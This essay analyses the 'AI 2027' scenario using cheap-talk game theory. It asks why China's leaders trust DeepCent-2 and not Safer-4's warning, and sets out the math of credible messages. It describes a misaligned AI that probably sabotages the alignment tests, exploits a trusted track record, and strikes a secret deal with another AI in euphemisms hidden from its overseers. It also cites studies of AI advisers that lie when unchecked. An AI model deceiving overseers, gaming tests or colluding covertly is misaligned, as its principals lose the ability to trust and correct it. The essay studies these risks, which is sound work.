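The Americans then offer a series of tests that Safer-4 designed and that China can run in its own datacenters. The Chinese tell older models to build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of security at the datacenters, but the two sides make no progress.

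AI 2027 explicitly credits persuasion, saying that China's AIs are now "superhuman at everything, including persuasion." But in the same sentence it says that they work in the military, advise the government, and have had time to prove their worth and produce "mountains of convincing evidence" that they can be trusted. Safer-4 has the persuasive skill too, but almost none of these other advantages.

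| | DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it appears to serve | China | The United States |
| Whom it really serves | Itself | The United States |
| Contact with China's leaders | Advises their government | Speaks through foreign diplomats |
| Useful work for China | Plenty | None |
| Control over the tests | Probably runs security where they take place | Designs them but can't supervise them |
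| Cost of believing it | None that the leaders can see | China's best AI, during an arms race |

The leaders have good reasons to suspect the Americans. In February the President chose the strategy called "We win, they lose." By then, American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them were slowing Chinese AI progress by 40%. DeepCent had to check its training data repeatedly in case the Americans had tampered with it. Now the same government wants to look inside China's best model. China stole Agent-2's weights the year before, so its leaders know how useful a model's weights are to a rival.

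Stalin made a similar mistake without any AI. In April 1941, two months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Winston Churchill warned him about German troop movements toward the Soviet border. Stalin suspected a provocation because Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war.

### Why a true warning can be worthless

In economists' standard model of this problem, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and sends a message, called "cheap talk", that is free to send and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such messages can carry more information when the two sides want more similar things.

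In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Sally, who is applying to a company that has one demanding job and one easy job. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, the company should believe what she says about her ability. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, her claim to be able gives the company no information, because she would make it whether or not it was true.

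The Americans are in much the same position as the second Sally. They want DeepCent-2 shut down whether or not it is loyal to China, because a disloyal DeepCent-2 threatens everyone and a loyal one is a formidable weapon in a rival's hands.

Interests are often only partly opposed, and then one side can still learn something from what the other says. Suppose Chinese leaders must decide what share of DeepCent-2's powers to take away, from 0 to 100%. The best share for China depends on how dangerous the AI is, which an American adviser knows and the leaders don't. Every share is equally likely to be the best one, and the Americans always want China to take away 12 percentage points more than is best for China.

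If the leaders believed exact numbers, an adviser who knew that the right answer was 40% would say 52%. If they learned to subtract 12 points, the adviser would say 64%. Vague reports can stay credible where exact numbers can't. Suppose "low" means below 26% and "high" means above it, and the leaders respond by settling on the midpoint of the range, 13% or 63%. An adviser who knows that the right answer is 20% wants them to settle on 32%, which is closer to 13% than to 63%. The adviser therefore honestly says "low", because "high" would move the leaders too far up.

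If *b* is the gap between the two sides' wishes, as a fraction of the whole range, the number of different messages that can stay credible is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1

| Extra share the adviser wants | Credible messages |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 4 points | 4 |
| 8 points | 3 |
| 12 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 |

With only one credible message, the leaders learn nothing, since they would hear it whatever the truth was.

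The formula has no term for how well the adviser argues. Sensible leaders ask what they would have heard if the facts were different, and a brilliant adviser would have argued just as well in that case. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. They are certain the Americans would warn them if it were, and 90% sure the Americans would warn them even if it weren't. The warning should then raise their estimate only to about 22%. Eloquence may even count against Safer-4, because a superintelligence could make a false case sound as good as a true one.

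The same reasoning applies to DeepCent-2, which would say it was loyal whether or not it was. Leaders who reasoned this way would ignore what both AIs said about DeepCent-2's loyalty, so their trust in it would have to come from its work or from the tests.

### How well the theory fits real advisers

Farrell and Rabin admit that real people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than the theory predicts. AI models can be surprisingly open too. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 40,000 messages from eight models playing the adviser in a game like the one above. In the basic versions of the game, the models typically stated the true number plus their own bias, so a listener could subtract the bias to recover the number. With a 12-point bias, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. When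 the researchers told the models how many categories a strategic adviser would use, the reasoning models often played that way, so they were able to play strategically but didn't do so unprompted.

Safer-4 may be just as open as DeepCent-2, but the Chinese leaders can't tell. They only know that Safer-4 could be strategic if the Americans wanted it to be.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) shows what can happen to a listener in this position. In its experiment, one AI described something, such as a used car or a job applicant, to another AI that had to work out the facts. When the listener couldn't check anything, the speaker lied and exaggerated much more. The listener judged the facts less accurately and, like the Chinese leaders, rejected more true claims. When the listener could see the truth about anything the speaker disclosed, the speaker mostly stopped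 lying and left things out instead.

In the same study, eloquence did not guarantee success. In the larger version of the game, an AI judge gave GPT-4.1-mini 3.98 out of 5 for how convincing its explanations were, almost level with the top score of 3.99, yet it was the least successful of the five speakers. It also scored zero for both lying and exaggerating. The game partly rewarded speakers for getting the listener to overrate them, so honesty was a handicap, and good explanations didn't make up for it.

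### The tests on Chinese machines

The cheap-talk model fits the warning better than the whole summit, because the Americans also offer tests. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, distinguishes cheap talk from hard evidence, where what a speaker can show depends on what is true. The offer by itself should have given China some reason to believe the Americans, since a bluffer would hesitate to let China run the tests on its own machines.

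But the tests could have been a trick too. Safer-4 could have hidden an attack in them, or designed them so that any AI would fail. Having older Chinese models build and run the tests was a sensible precaution against the Americans, but it left DeepCent-2 able to tamper with them. The scenario never confirms that it did, and the older models may have been too weak to catch a superintelligence anyway. In either case, the leaders would probably have seen DeepCent-2 pass whatever the truth was, much as the Oversight Committee did with Agent-5's fake tool.

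The AI Futures Project also considers whether American officials could use an AI-built lie detector to convince Chinese leaders that they were telling the truth about DeepCent-2. But China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 might sabotage a Chinese one to make honest Americans look like liars.

In theory, as Wolitzky explains, a decision-maker can sometimes get the truth from two rival advisers by threatening that, if they disagree, he will do something they would both hate. The Chinese leaders have no good threat of this kind. The Americans would always disagree if that got DeepCent-2 shut down, and DeepCent-2 would always disagree if that kept it running. The threat of war might frighten both, but it would be far too dangerous a way to check a test result.

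A test site with new machines that neither AI had touched would have been more practical, but by 2028 humans probably couldn't have designed the tests without an AI's help.

### DeepCent-2's record

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how somebody whose motives are uncertain can earn trust by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work. This describes China's AIs well, and they don't need charm to earn trust this way. The paper also covers when it is advantageous to exploit such a reputation, which DeepCent-2 eventually does.

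A good record is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. Suppose the leaders think there is a 60% chance that an AI is loyal, a 20% chance that it is disloyal and careless, and a 20% chance that it is disloyal and patient. Enough months of good behavior would rule out the careless kind and raise the chance of loyalty to 75%. Further months wouldn't raise it any more, because a patient, disloyal AI would behave as well as a loyal one.

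DeepCent-2 is also still new in June, so much of the record must belong to DeepCent-1, the model that DeepCent distrusted in January. The leaders seem to have mistakenly transferred their trust from one system to the next, as people do with a company's products. DeepCent-2 wouldn't have to say much to encourage this.

### The secret bargain in July

In July DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal without telling China's leaders. It admits that it is completely misaligned and doesn't care about China at all, but in a way it can deny, perhaps through euphemisms in its public writing that only another superintelligence would understand.

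The United States is stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more, DeepCent-2 will let the Americans replace the Chinese government. Neither AI trusts the other or tries to win its trust. They rely on a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public peace treaty.

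The Americans now have a confession, but they can't use it to convince Beijing, because humans would have to take Safer-4's word for what the euphemisms meant and China doesn't trust Safer-4. The Americans also have much less reason to keep trying, since they stand to gain from the betrayal. Although the Chinese leaders misjudged DeepCent-2, they were right to suspect that American advice served American interests. They learn the truth around 2030, when their own AI systems sabotage their efforts to suppress pro-democracy protests.

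### Is the scenario consistent?

Superhuman persuasion works on Chinese leaders when it comes from DeepCent-2 but not from Safer-4, which may seem odd. The scenario's best defense is that even a superb persuader needs access and time. DeepCent-2 works for the leaders and can point to useful results, while Safer-4 gets a few conversations through foreign diplomats.

But access, time and useful work are ordinary causes of trust. Leaders will usually trust a loyal-seeming minister with a good record over a foreign ambassador, even if the ambassador is the better speaker. If these causes explain why Chinese leaders trust DeepCent-2 and disbelieve Safer-4, superhuman persuasion explains little, and AI 2027 could drop the words "including persuasion" without damaging the plot.

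DeepCent-2's persuasion could still matter as a defense against Safer-4's. Safer-4 never argues with unaided humans, because DeepCent-2 is on the laptops and can answer every point. Their persuasive abilities may cancel out, so Safer-4's failure doesn't show that superhuman persuasion is weak.

This makes the substitution test unusually demanding for DeepCent-2. If DeepCent-2 had only a typical lobbyist's political skill and Safer-4 kept its full skill, Safer-4 might find the most worried person in the Chinese delegation and suggest a test he could accept. But Safer-4 would still have to overcome the reassuring test results, months of American cyberattacks, and the leaders' fear of losing the race. A lobbyist could remind the leaders of all three, so DeepCent-2 would probably keep their trust, though less securely. If both AIs had only a lobbyist's skill, the leaders' choice would be even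 more plausible.

Chinese leaders' choice probably depends more on what they would lose by acting on the American warning than on how persuasive either AI is. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, China's AI steers experts into doubting the American findings, but DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, because its own AI is by then nearly as capable. In AI 2027, China has no comparable replacement for DeepCent-2 in June 2028, so acting on the warning would mean facing Safer-4 with older models.
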